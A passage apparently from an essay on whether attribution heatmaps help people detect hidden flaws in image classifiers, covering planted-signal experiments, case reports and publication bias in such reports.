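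The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't already know about the planted signal, especially if it was hard to see, like a blurred background. If a network relies on blur, its map may highlight the background or the edge of the object, but a viewer couldn't tell from either that sharpness was the cause. Attribution maps also appeared to show reliance on a planted signal in networks that didn't use it.

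These results are compatible with the case reports. A heatmap is most useful when the flaw is visible, confined to one place and strange enough for someone to notice. The husky experiment by Colin and colleagues also had such a flaw, and it showed the largest benefit of their three tasks. A user who already suspects a particular flaw can test for it by editing the image, with or without a map.

A case report with a follow-up test can establish that one classifier had a flaw and that a map helped someone find it, but not how often maps reveal flaws, because people seldom publish accounts of maps that revealed nothing. If maps reveal the hidden flaw in ten of 40 flawed classifiers, and only the teams that found those ten flaws publish, readers will see ten successes and none of the 30 failures. Researchers can supply the missing cases by planting flaws, but only for the kinds of flaw they think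 to plant.
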